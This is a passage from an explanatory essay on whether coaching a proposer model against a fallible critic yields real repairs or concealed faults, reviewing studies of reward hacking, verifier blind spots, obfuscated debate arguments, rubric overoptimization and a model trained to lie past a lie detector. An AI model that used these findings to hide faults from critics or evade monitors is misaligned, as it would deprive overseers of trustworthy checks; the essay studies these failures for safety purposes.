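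This makes sense if the value of revising depends on how much of the failed attempt is worth keeping. *REPOT* (2026), whose method keeps the valid opening steps of a failed attempt and asks the model to redo the rest, gives a condition for this. Let *p* be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, *q* the chance that it fails but leaves a usable opening, and *r* the chance that repair then works. A fresh draw after a failure works with probability *b*, or *b′* when the failure left nothing usable. Repair does better when

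*q*(*r* − *b*) > (1 − *p* − *q*)(*b* − *b′*).

Since *b* averages over both sorts of failure, this reduces to whether repair succeeds more often than a fresh draw would on the tasks where the failed attempt left a usable opening. Much of the hospital's plan was fine, so repairing it probably makes more sense than starting again.

The coding and proof experiments judge success with a test suite or a proof checker. They measure how well models can repair failed attempts but provide little evidence about concealment, because rewording a false proof doesn't get it past a proof checker. The anchoring that Verma found could be more of a problem with a fallible critic, which might well approve a near-copy of a rejected plan with the offending sentence replaced, whereas a near-copy of a failed program usually fails again.

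### When coaching makes approved plans more trustworthy

Since coaching can produce both repairs and concealments, what matters is the mix. Suppose that without coaching the critic passes *S*₀ sound plans and *U*₀ unsound ones. Coaching gets more plans approved, of which *R* are repairs and *H* are concealments. The sound share of approved plans was *S*₀/(*S*₀ + *U*₀) and becomes (*S*₀ + *R*)/(*S*₀ + *U*₀ + *R* + *H*). The new share is a weighted average of the old share and the sound share among the added plans, so it rises exactly when

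*R*/(*R* + *H*) > *S*₀/(*S*₀ + *U*₀).

In other words, the plans that coaching adds have to be sound more often than the plans the critic was already passing.

Using MacDermott's numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans are sound. The critic passes 90 sound and 90 unsound plans, and rejects the other 10 sound and 810 unsound ones. A coach then works on the 810 rejected unsound plans. For simplicity, we assume that the critic passes every plan that is repaired or has its flaws concealed, and that the 10 rejected sound plans stay rejected.

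| What happens after the rejections | Approved and sound | Approved and unsound | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The proposer redraws all 820 rejected plans once, independently | 164 | 164 | 50% |
| Coaching repairs 30% of the 810 and conceals the fault in 10% | 333 | 171 | 66% |
| Coaching repairs 20% and conceals the fault in 40% | 252 | 414 | 38% |

With the better coach, the critic approves about as many unsound plans as it does after one round of resampling (171 against 164), and twice as many sound ones. With the worse coach, it also approves many more sound plans than it did originally, but an approved plan is less likely to be sound than it was without coaching.

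The employer can't tell which coach is better by counting approvals, which rise from 180 to 504 with the better coach and to 666 with the worse one. To estimate *R* and *H*, somebody has to check a sample of the revised plans without relying on the critic.

The condition is also harder to meet when the critic is good, so coaching is most likely to reduce trust in approved plans where that trust was justified. If 95% of the plans a critic passes are sound, coaching must produce more than 19 repairs for every concealment to raise that share. If only 10% are sound, coaching raises the share even with eight concealments for every repair.

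### The share of unsound plans and the number of them

The number of approved unsound plans rises from 90 to 171 even with the better coach. Whether this matters depends on what the employer does with approved plans.

If the employer carries out only a fixed number of the approved plans, the share that is unsound matters more than the total. An employer that can carry out 180 plans, chosen at random from those approved, would carry out 90 unsound ones without coaching and about 61 with the better coach. The share also matters more for the hospital, which needs only one plan.

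If the employer carries out every approved plan, the numbers of sound and unsound plans matter as well as the sound share. If each unsound plan does *c* times as much harm as a sound plan does good, coaching is worthwhile only when *R* is greater than *c* × *H*. So *c* must be below 3 for the better coach, with 243 repairs and 81 concealments, and below one half for the worse coach. When a single unsound plan could be disastrous, *c* may be in the thousands, and then even the better coach does more harm than good, although it raises the sound share to 66%.

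The post *when should we train against a scheming monitor* reaches a similar result about training whole models. Its monitor looks for signs that a model is deceiving its developers. In its worked example, 60% of the models the developer might end up with are bad in ways the monitor detects, at least 30% are good, and at most 10% are bad in ways it misses. If training only removes the detectable ones, the share of good models rises to 75%, but the share of undetected bad ones also rises, to 25%. To keep that second share at 10%, training must improve the ratio of good models to undetected bad ones by a factor of at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3. The post finds little evidence that training would generalize that well, so it advises against training in this case. A commenter defends training on the monitor's findings for frequent faults that each do little harm, which fits the rule about *c*.

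A coach that works before submission has one advantage here, because it also sees the 90 unsound plans that the critic would have passed. Each one it repairs means one fewer unsound approval. But to bring the better coach's 171 unsound approvals back to 90, it would have to repair 81 of those 90 plans, and the critic cannot help find them.

### Asking the same critic again

Having the same critic judge approved plans again is an unreliable way to remove the unsound ones. They were approved because the critic missed their faults, and a critic that missed a fault once will probably miss it again. If it repeats all its verdicts, the second review removes no plans. If its mistakes in the second review were instead independent of those in the first, it would pass about 300 of the 333 sound plans among the better coach's 504 approved plans, and 17 of the 171 unsound ones. About 95% of the remaining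 plans would then be sound.

Iyengar tested repeated judging with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The proportional increase was larger for wrong answers, and Iyengar shows that, on any one task with enough candidates, extra calls make an accepted answer less trustworthy exactly when this happens. The extra calls changed the rate of correct final answers by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

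The same procedure did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and the rate of correct final answers rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. Voting works when most judges reject most wrong answers and different judges make mistakes on different answers. Concealed faults are unlikely to meet that condition, since each has already passed a critic that had objected to the same plan before. Iyengar also used a mixture of eight models, and a single critic asked nine times would presumably repeat the same mistakes more often.

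## Which of the critic's errors coaching exploits

Asking the critic to review a plan again helps only with mistakes it makes by chance. Critics also approve some unsound plans no matter how many times they read them, and coaching affects each kind of error differently.

In the hospital example, the critic might know that backups need testing but skip that paragraph in a hurry. This is a random mistake, and on another day it would have caught the fault. Or it might check staffing, timing and cost but not whether anyone has restored the backup, although it would recognize the fault at once if somebody pointed it out. A critic that has seen many such projects might be confident that a weekend is too short for this one but unable to name the step that will overrun, while each step looks reasonable to the approver. Finally, the two databases might handle simultaneous edits differently, so that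 copying loses some prescriptions. A critic that knows too little about databases could read the relevant page several times and miss the problem.

The critic's blind spots include faults it never looks for and faults it isn't able to detect. Pointing the critic at a fault it missed usually shows which kind it is. If the critic then objects, it hadn't been looking for the fault, and adding it to the critic's checklist would help. If it still sees nothing wrong, catching the fault requires a better critic.

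### Random mistakes

A coach can't teach a proposer to trigger a mistake that doesn't depend on the plan's contents. It can only have the proposer resubmit the plan until the critic happens to make the mistake. If the critic overlooks the untested backup in one reading out of ten, independently each time, the same plan has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting through at least once in five submissions. Limiting resubmissions largely solves this problem.

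Training involves many thousands of submissions, but random mistakes do surprisingly little harm there. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of RL with automatic checkers, mostly on maths and code. Suppose a checker rewards a wrong answer with probability *ρ*⁺ and rejects a right one with probability *ρ*⁻, whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns on average

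*J* = 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻

more than a wrong one. Common training methods compare each answer with other answers to the same question, so only this difference matters. A checker that is wrong 20% of the time in both directions has a *J* of 0.6. The model still learns to give right answers, only more slowly. If *J* is 0 it learns nothing, and if *J* is negative it learns to give wrong answers.

In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the flips. But another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, a collapse that *J* alone doesn't predict. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving far from the original model.

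### Faults the critic never looks for

Coaching can exploit the critic's errors much more when the critic regularly overlooks the same fault. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted blind spots in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In some runs, the checker rewarded every correct answer and also any answer containing a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but only 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

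The models did more than insert the word, because the reward had favoured a whole style of answer. With "Certainly", they adopted a chatty opening but still mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote a program they couldn't run and made up its output instead of doing the calculation.

Adapting to a checker's quirks can be harmless. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject right answers in a certain format, the models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. Similarly, if the critic rejects unnumbered plans, a coach does no damage by telling the hospital's proposer to number its steps.

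A checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome of training, which could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature, multiplied by how much extra reward the feature brought. When the feature was a word that earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

Models also miss some blind spots. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another study, software tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model didn't learn to produce more of them over 800 steps.

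These experiments had no coach, but they suggest that coaching could teach a proposer evasions it wouldn't learn alone. Without a coach, the proposer might almost never produce the kind of revision that gets past the critic, so training would have nothing to reinforce. A coach that suggested such a revision even occasionally could make it common enough to learn.

### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

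Unlike an arithmetic answer, a plan can be good in some respects and bad in others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task closer to planning in this respect, but one that a program can still grade exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model reads a request that an access policy allows or blocks, and explains which features of the request account for the decision.

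Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and only 124,416 combinations are possible, so the exact checker can check them all to find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision. It scores an explanation on precision (*P*), the share of cited features that matter, and recall (*R*), the share of the necessary features that it cites. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), minus penalties for excessive length or for getting the decision wrong. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others, *P* is 3/8, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.55, whereas a checker that only measures recall would give it a score of 1.

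Arunkumar and colleagues degraded the checker in seven ways and trained the model against each version for 150 steps. The exact checker also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect training. The table shows true scores on policies that the model had not trained on. Where it gives two figures, they come from two runs. The model scored 0.731 before training.

| Checker used in training | True score afterwards |
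|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Lacks one rule of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.821 |
| The same, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, 30% | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Measures recall only | 0.692 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

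Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. With the recall-only checker, the model learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.1 to 7.4, and the true score fell below its starting level, to 0.692, while the checker's score reached 0.974. Anyone who saw only the checker's score would have thought the model was nearly perfect. A coach could produce the same effect in a plan by adding risks and contingencies, if the critic checks that the important ones are there but not whether the others belong.

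Heavy random noise did about as much damage here as padding. This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to, because a checker that misreads each of ten features with probability 15% misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations. Noise also differed from padding in practice, because the noisy checker's own score ended below the true one, which would at least have given the employer a reason to investigate.

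A checker with a missing rule did no measurable harm. It gave some explanations the wrong score but still ranked them in nearly the right order, and training depends mainly on the order. It scored the worse of two explanations higher at most 4% of the time, compared with 13% for the recall-only checker and 21% for the one that rewarded citing enough features. A critic can therefore miss some faults without teaching the proposer anything bad, as long as this doesn't make worse plans score higher than better ones.

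The results come from one narrow task, and the recall-only figure in the table comes from a single run. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and a second model, the checker in the last row again lowered true scores relative to exact training in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference.

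### What the critic's feedback reveals

The models in these experiments learned about the checkers from scores alone. In the arithmetic experiments the score was 0 or 1, so a model can learn about a checker from verdicts without explanations if it gets many of them.

A single verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a coach would need many verdicts to locate a blind spot. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits and shows whether a revision helped even when the plan still fails. If replacing the sentence about the backup raises the hospital plan's score from 4 to 6, the coach learns that wording alone was worth two points.

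A written objection reveals more about the critic's blind spots than a verdict or a score does. If the coach knows of five serious faults in a plan and the critic's long, careful objection lists only three, the other two are probably faults the critic can't detect. But a written objection is also the most useful feedback for an honest repair, since a proposer told only that its plan was rejected may not know what to fix. Nobody seems to have compared how much verdicts, scores and written objections each help proposers fix faults and how much they help them hide faults.

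A coach that is stronger than the critic may not need the critic's feedback. It can find the plan's faults and judge which ones a less capable reader would overlook. If it comes from the same model family as the critic, it may also predict the critic's verdict quite accurately. Limiting what the critic reveals wouldn't help much then. This problem could arise in Christiano's proposal, because his coach is meant to be better equipped than his critic.

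Coaching can exploit the critic's errors without any intention to deceive. A coach could sincerely suggest twenty ways to improve a paragraph, and the proposer could keep the one the critic passes.

Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects separates failures that need an opponent from failures that don't. His "regressional" effect covers random mistakes, since the plan with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. His "causal" effect covers changes to something that usually accompanies quality but doesn't produce it, such as a confident sentence about recovery procedures. Only the "adversarial" effect involves someone with different goals who exploits the measure. A coach rewarded for approvals may come to do this, but the other two effects can leave the hospital with a useless backup well before then.

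### Faults beyond the critic's ability

As coaching makes the proposer more capable, more of its remaining faults will be ones the critic can't recognize. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhou and colleagues tested a verifier that had no reference answers. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger. The experiment involved no RL, so the stronger models had not learned to get around the verifier. Their wrong answers were evidently just harder to recognize.

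A true negative rate of 0.17 means 83% of wrong answers pass. Suppose the verifier also passes 90% of right answers. Its approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90/0.83, or about 1.1. With the weaker model, where 32% of wrong answers pass, the factor would be 0.90/0.32, or about 2.8. The stronger model makes fewer mistakes, so its approved answers may still be more reliable overall, but the verifier adds almost nothing to that reliability.

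This is Garrabrant's "extremal" effect, in which a measure that works over an ordinary range fails outside it. The hospital may have chosen its critic because it judged ordinary staff's plans well. That record is weak evidence of how well it will judge plans from a proposer with an expert coach, even if every revision the coach suggested was a real repair.

### Faults the critic cannot explain

A critic may know that a plan is unsound and still lose the argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, encountered this in tests of debate with human debaters and judges, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was wrong, but neither knew where the fatal error was.

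Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows that it has smaller factors but doesn't reveal them, and finding them is far beyond any known practical method. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factors below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. If the judge asks for more detail, the debaters can divide the ranges further, but the honest debater still can't say which part contains the error.

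A judge could probably see through this example, since the honest argument relies on a short proof and looks quite different. Barnes and Christiano found more convincing cases in physics. As far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every question they had been studying, and the results resembled honest arguments. Honest arguments are often long too, and a single mistake can also make them fail. If one of 200 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 5% of the time.

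The critic's reason for doubt may also be hard to explain. Barnes and Christiano mention intuition based on many examples, which a critic might have after watching many weekend migrations overrun. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a related reason: an argument can be short in a form an AI can judge but impossibly long in a form a human can judge.

A coach rewarded for approvals benefits from faults like these without fixing them. It could do this by accident if it advised the proposer to break the weekend into 200 detailed tasks, each with a plausible estimate. The total would still be too short, but the critic could no longer point to a single number that is wrong. The approver can't simply trust unexplained objections, because the critic could raise them against sound plans too.

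### What later debate theory answers

A later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes what the critic has to prove. The proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer must then identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The proposer will most likely pick a true one, and because the critic's estimate for it is off by only 0.1, the proposer earns very little. Failing to find the flaw therefore no longer makes the critic lose. If the sub-claims are all true and the proposer knows why, it can defeat a critic that rates them too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest critic can win on average against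 a dishonest proposer with comparable computing effort, provided each claim splits into only a few parts. The current version of their paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

The drawback is that some sound arguments lose. An honest proposer can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that when each sub-claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing, for some small *ρ*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one wrong finding is enough, and *ρ* is 50.

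*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which the critic wins outright if it shows that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities it can calculate, and the debate continues there. If the proposer falsely claims that two thirds of the papers support its conclusion, it must have misrepresented at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support, so a random pick from those papers finds a misrepresented one with probability at least 1/4. With three such levels, each debate finds a flaw with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 debates find one 95% of the time. A full search with 99 papers at each level would cover 970,299 items.

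Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgment. Their results therefore solve the obfuscated arguments problem for stable arguments, but not for arguments that depend on every step being right.

Many plans are of the second kind. If the hospital's switch needs all 40 of its steps to work, *ρ* is 40, and the critic could get the plan rejected as too sensitive even if it is sound. A plan with slack in the schedule and an independent fallback would do better.

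In the proofs of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic can draw on abilities comparable to the proposer's. If a stronger coach helps write the argument, the critic presumably has to match the proposer and coach together. All of these results are mathematical. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), which develops related theory, lists as an open problem whether debates between language models behave as the theory predicts.

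## What training experiments show: better plans or hidden faults

Two training experiments with language models show what can happen when a proposer adapts to a critic without coaching. In one, a model learned to write research plans that experts mostly preferred to the ones it wrote before training. In the other, a model could end up lying in more than 85% of its answers, usually without setting off the lie detector that helped grade them. Both models learned only from scores or preferences and could not revise rejected answers.

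### A critic with a hidden rubric

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model to plan research without carrying the research out, which is slow, expensive and, in medicine, sometimes unethical. They used one model to write training examples from published papers. Each example contained the goal the paper's researchers had started with, a list of features a valid plan would need, and a short reference solution. Another model kept the best example from each paper and cut its list to ten items. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers, and separate sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects.

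In one example, the goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as that the method needs no manual work. Others cover requirements the goal leaves out, such as a rule for deciding when to stop editing.

The proposer, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. The critic, a frozen copy of the same model, also saw the ten items and the reference solution. For each item, the critic listed which of seven general guidelines the plan violated, for example by being vague, overlooking a flaw or costing more than necessary. An item counted as satisfied only if the critic listed no violations, and the reward was the share of satisfied items.

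The rubric gives the critic knowledge that the proposer lacks, which is roughly what Christiano wanted. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter proposer, training with the rubric raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%, as judged by a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet. The share reached only 20.9% without the goal-specific items and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

Training the same small model to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4%. The model picked up their style, including the opening word, but began to miss requirements that the goal stated explicitly. A coach that mainly shows its proposer examples of good plans could cause the same problem.

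In early runs, RL made the plans much longer. A longer plan is more likely to mention each item, and model judges also tend to favour long answers. Goel and colleagues did not limit the length of the model's reasoning, but they subtracted a full point from the reward if the plan itself exceeded 750 words, so even a perfect plan earned nothing if it was too long. This prevents the proposer from scoring well through length alone, although it can still fill the 750 words with unnecessary detail.

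### What the experts could judge

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the model before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. The trained model's plans averaged 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's.

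| Question for the experts | Comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. This is decent evidence that the critic applied sensible criteria, but it doesn't show that the rubric covered every serious fault.

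When the experts applied the rubric themselves, they generally marked an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. By that standard, the trained model satisfied 79.8% of items and the original model 73.8%. Model judges were much stricter. When most of the experts considered an item satisfied, individual judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. Lenient grading can miss faults like the hospital's untested backup, because a plan that mentions a backup addresses recovery even if the backup is untested.

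Nobody carried out any of the plans, so experts who said a plan would lead to better outcomes were making a forecast, and a persuasive plan could have misled them. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people who check them under time pressure, without making the model right more often. Goel and colleagues' experts knew the field and had more time, which should have made them harder to fool. But the study had no independent record of which plans were sound, so it couldn't detect whether the experts were fooled. Most research on the problem has a similar gap. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that earlier studies infer the problem from separate evaluations because the true reward for an individual output isn't available.

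Only models judged the plans for medicine and the preprints. Goel and colleagues' abstract reports relative gains of 12% to 22% from a jury of three frontier models, while their results section gives 10% to 15% for models tested in the field they trained on. The absolute gains are a few percentage points. On computer-science preprints, for example, the model trained on machine-learning goals satisfied 35.7% of rubric items, up from 31.7%. The jury also split when its members compared medical plans directly instead of scoring them against the rubric. GPT-5-Thinking preferred the trained model's plan in 60.7% of comparisons and Gemini-2.5-Pro in 69.1%, but Claude-4-Sonnet in only 28.5%.

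### Where the critic's scores kept rising

The critic's scores rose throughout training. Claude-4-Sonnet, which did not affect the reward, scored the same plans with the same rubric. Its scores also rose at first, but after about 120 steps they stopped keeping up with the critic's. Goel and colleagues found a likely reason for this overoptimization in the later plans, which contained more superfluous detail that may have fooled the critic. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

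Stopping there didn't avoid the problem entirely. The critic was a poor judge of cost and effort. Its efficiency scores for the plans rose during training while Claude-4-Sonnet's fell, and the experts also found the step-100 model's plans more complicated than necessary. The same training run that improved the plans in areas the critic judged well therefore also made them less efficient.

The decision to stop at step 100 depended on a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, which was not very reliable. It agreed with the majority of the experts 50% of the time on which of two plans was better overall. Its rubric scores may still be informative on average, but a developer wouldn't want to rely on them to detect a rare and serious fault. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues accept that human experts would then have to do this checking.

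Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same curve in 2022. They used one reward model for training and treated another as the true judge. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, the true score at first rises in proportion to √*K* and then declines, where *K* measures how far training has moved the model from its original behaviour. Later experiments found a similar curve in methods that use no separate reward model. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the decline depends on the size of the reward model but only weakly on the size of the model in training. Developers can slow the decline by retraining the reward model on new human feedback during training, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round brings a smaller gain.

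*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the critic's mistakes through training. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the rubric items for which the model being trained had newly begun to earn credit, and judged whether it deserved that credit. With a weak critic, the share of these items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger critic, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

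The weak critic made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the kinds were much the same. Both gave credit when a plan met only part of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required point. For example, if an item requires that the hospital's staff have a backup and have restored it, such a critic might pass a plan that includes only the backup. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so training seems to have produced more of the mistakes the critic was already making rather than new kinds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that flattery, self-praise and verbosity also win undeserved credit.

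Goel and colleagues' critic may have started out weak as well. The same comparison of critics included a model of its family and size. In 37% of its medical judgments and 31% of its scientific ones, that model gave credit that most of the frontier judges rejected. Goel and colleagues had noticed this leniency and made their critic stricter by having it list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

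Scores can become inflated without training. Pan and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a model repeatedly revised essays using feedback from a model judge, the judge's scores rose while human ratings did not keep up. Wu and Raghunathan later found the same inflation in mathematics with an untrained verifier.

### Rubrics the proposer can guess

A proposer can also earn credit by paraphrasing the question, because some rubric items can be worked out from the question alone. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to identify such items. It picked out 31% of the items in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning data and 34% of those in their preprint data.

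Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% in their own data by writing each question from a paper's goal and background, and basing the criteria on its methods and experiments. The overlap in the earlier data is partly useful, because a critic should check that a plan addresses the stated requirements. It becomes a problem when the critic accepts a restatement of a requirement as evidence that the plan meets it.

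Their training also includes a step that resembles coaching. One copy of the model is given the critic's rubric and acts as a teacher. Another copy writes a plan without the rubric, and training moves its choice of each word towards the teacher's. Ordinary RL follows, with the rubric as the reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.74 to 35.84 with the teacher alone, to 35.86 with RL alone, and to 38.55 with both.

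Learning from the teacher alone improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model for about 200 steps, then made it worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to information that only the teacher has. A proposer might likewise copy the habits of a coach that has the checklist, without understanding what those habits are for. A model did all the scoring in the main experiments, so they don't show whether the resulting plans would work better in practice.

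### Answers scored with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a task where the truth is known. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an assistant's records show that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one says everything has been normal. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background.

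The setting imitates a developer with two kinds of human labellers. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer when they don't notice the deception. Expensive labellers always notice it and prefer the truthful answer, but the developer can't afford to have them check every answer. So the developer trains a lie detector on a small sample that the expensive labellers have checked, and sends those labellers only the answers the detector flags. The detector uses a model's internal activity instead of its words.

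Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it catches. If the detector catches a share *d* of all lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

Telling the truth earns a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying earns more only when *d*, the share of lies the detector catches, is below one third. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would earn about 0.29 on average. A model that can pick out the lies the detector misses earns up to 2, however many other lies the detector would catch.

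The experiments used two training methods. The on-policy method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and a reward model scores them. In the off-policy method, the model learns from answers already in the data set instead of trying out its own. Three of the resulting models, tested on 100 questions each, illustrate the difference.

| Training | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
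|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

The second model lied in almost every answer, although the detector caught more than half of the lies in the training data. The model had learned which lies the detector misses. Almost all of its answers scored below the threshold for flagging lies during training. Many still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught some of them but also flagged more truthful answers as lies.

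The Llama model that Cundy and Gleave started from already lied in about 22% of its answers, often because the background instructed it to or because the lie was harmless. With realistic detectors, off-policy training kept the rate below 25%. The training therefore didn't always make the model more honest, but it also didn't lead the model to evade the detector often.

### Exploration

Whether a model learns to evade the detector depends partly on whether it can try out different answers during training. In on-policy training, several of the model's own answers to the same question are scored, so it can learn which wording made the difference. In off-policy training, it gets one truthful and one deceptive answer to each question, both written by someone else. It can learn from these roughly how often labellers prefer lies, but it has little chance to learn which lies get past the detector.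 As the detector got worse, the off-policy models gradually lied more often, while the on-policy models switched abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive.

Better information about the detector also makes evasion easier. In the main experiments, the reward model learned from labellers' choices, which only roughly reflected what the detector had caught. Cundy and Gleave then trained a reward model on the exact rewards. In this comparison, models trained with the new reward model stayed deceptive until the detector caught about 75% of lies, compared with about 60% for those trained with the original. A coach that understands the critic well could have a similar effect.

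A proposer that submits several revisions and sees which one passes is experimenting the way the on-policy models do. If it can learn only from a fixed archive of past plans and verdicts, it has fewer chances to test what gets past the critic. But it would probably also learn less about making good plans, because on-policy methods generally work better than off-policy ones.

### The accuracy of the detector

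On-policy training produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, and overwhelmingly deceptive ones when it caught less than about 70%. The change is probably this abrupt in part because the reward model has to learn which lies the detector misses. When the detector misses few lies, the reward model has too few examples to learn to recognize them well. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains the whole jump. When the share of lies the detector caught fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognized rose from about 35% to 55%, while the share of lies in the trained model's answers rose from about 25% to 90%.

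A developer can catch more lies by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. To catch more than 99% of lies, this detector had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. That rate is workable when an expensive labeller reviews each flagged answer and clears the truthful ones. Another version skipped the review and counted every alarm against the answer. Preliminary results suggested that deception in this version increased again at the highest detection rates, perhaps because false alarms taught the reward model more about what the detector reacts to. A critic that rejects many sound plans could have the same side effect, as well as wasting the proposer's work.

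It isn't clear how model size affects the results. Cundy and Gleave saw no definite trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors become more accurate on larger models, but those models also need fewer examples to find a detector's weaknesses. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* describes a later preprint which found that, with a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter one. The trend held only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and it was sensitive to the kind of question.

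Training against monitors that read a model's written reasoning has likewise sometimes changed the reasoning so that it no longer alarms the monitor.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The training then maximizes

reward − *β* × KL,

where KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the new model's answers are from the original's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give that answer than the original was. If nothing has changed, it is 0. The coefficient *β* sets how much drift costs.

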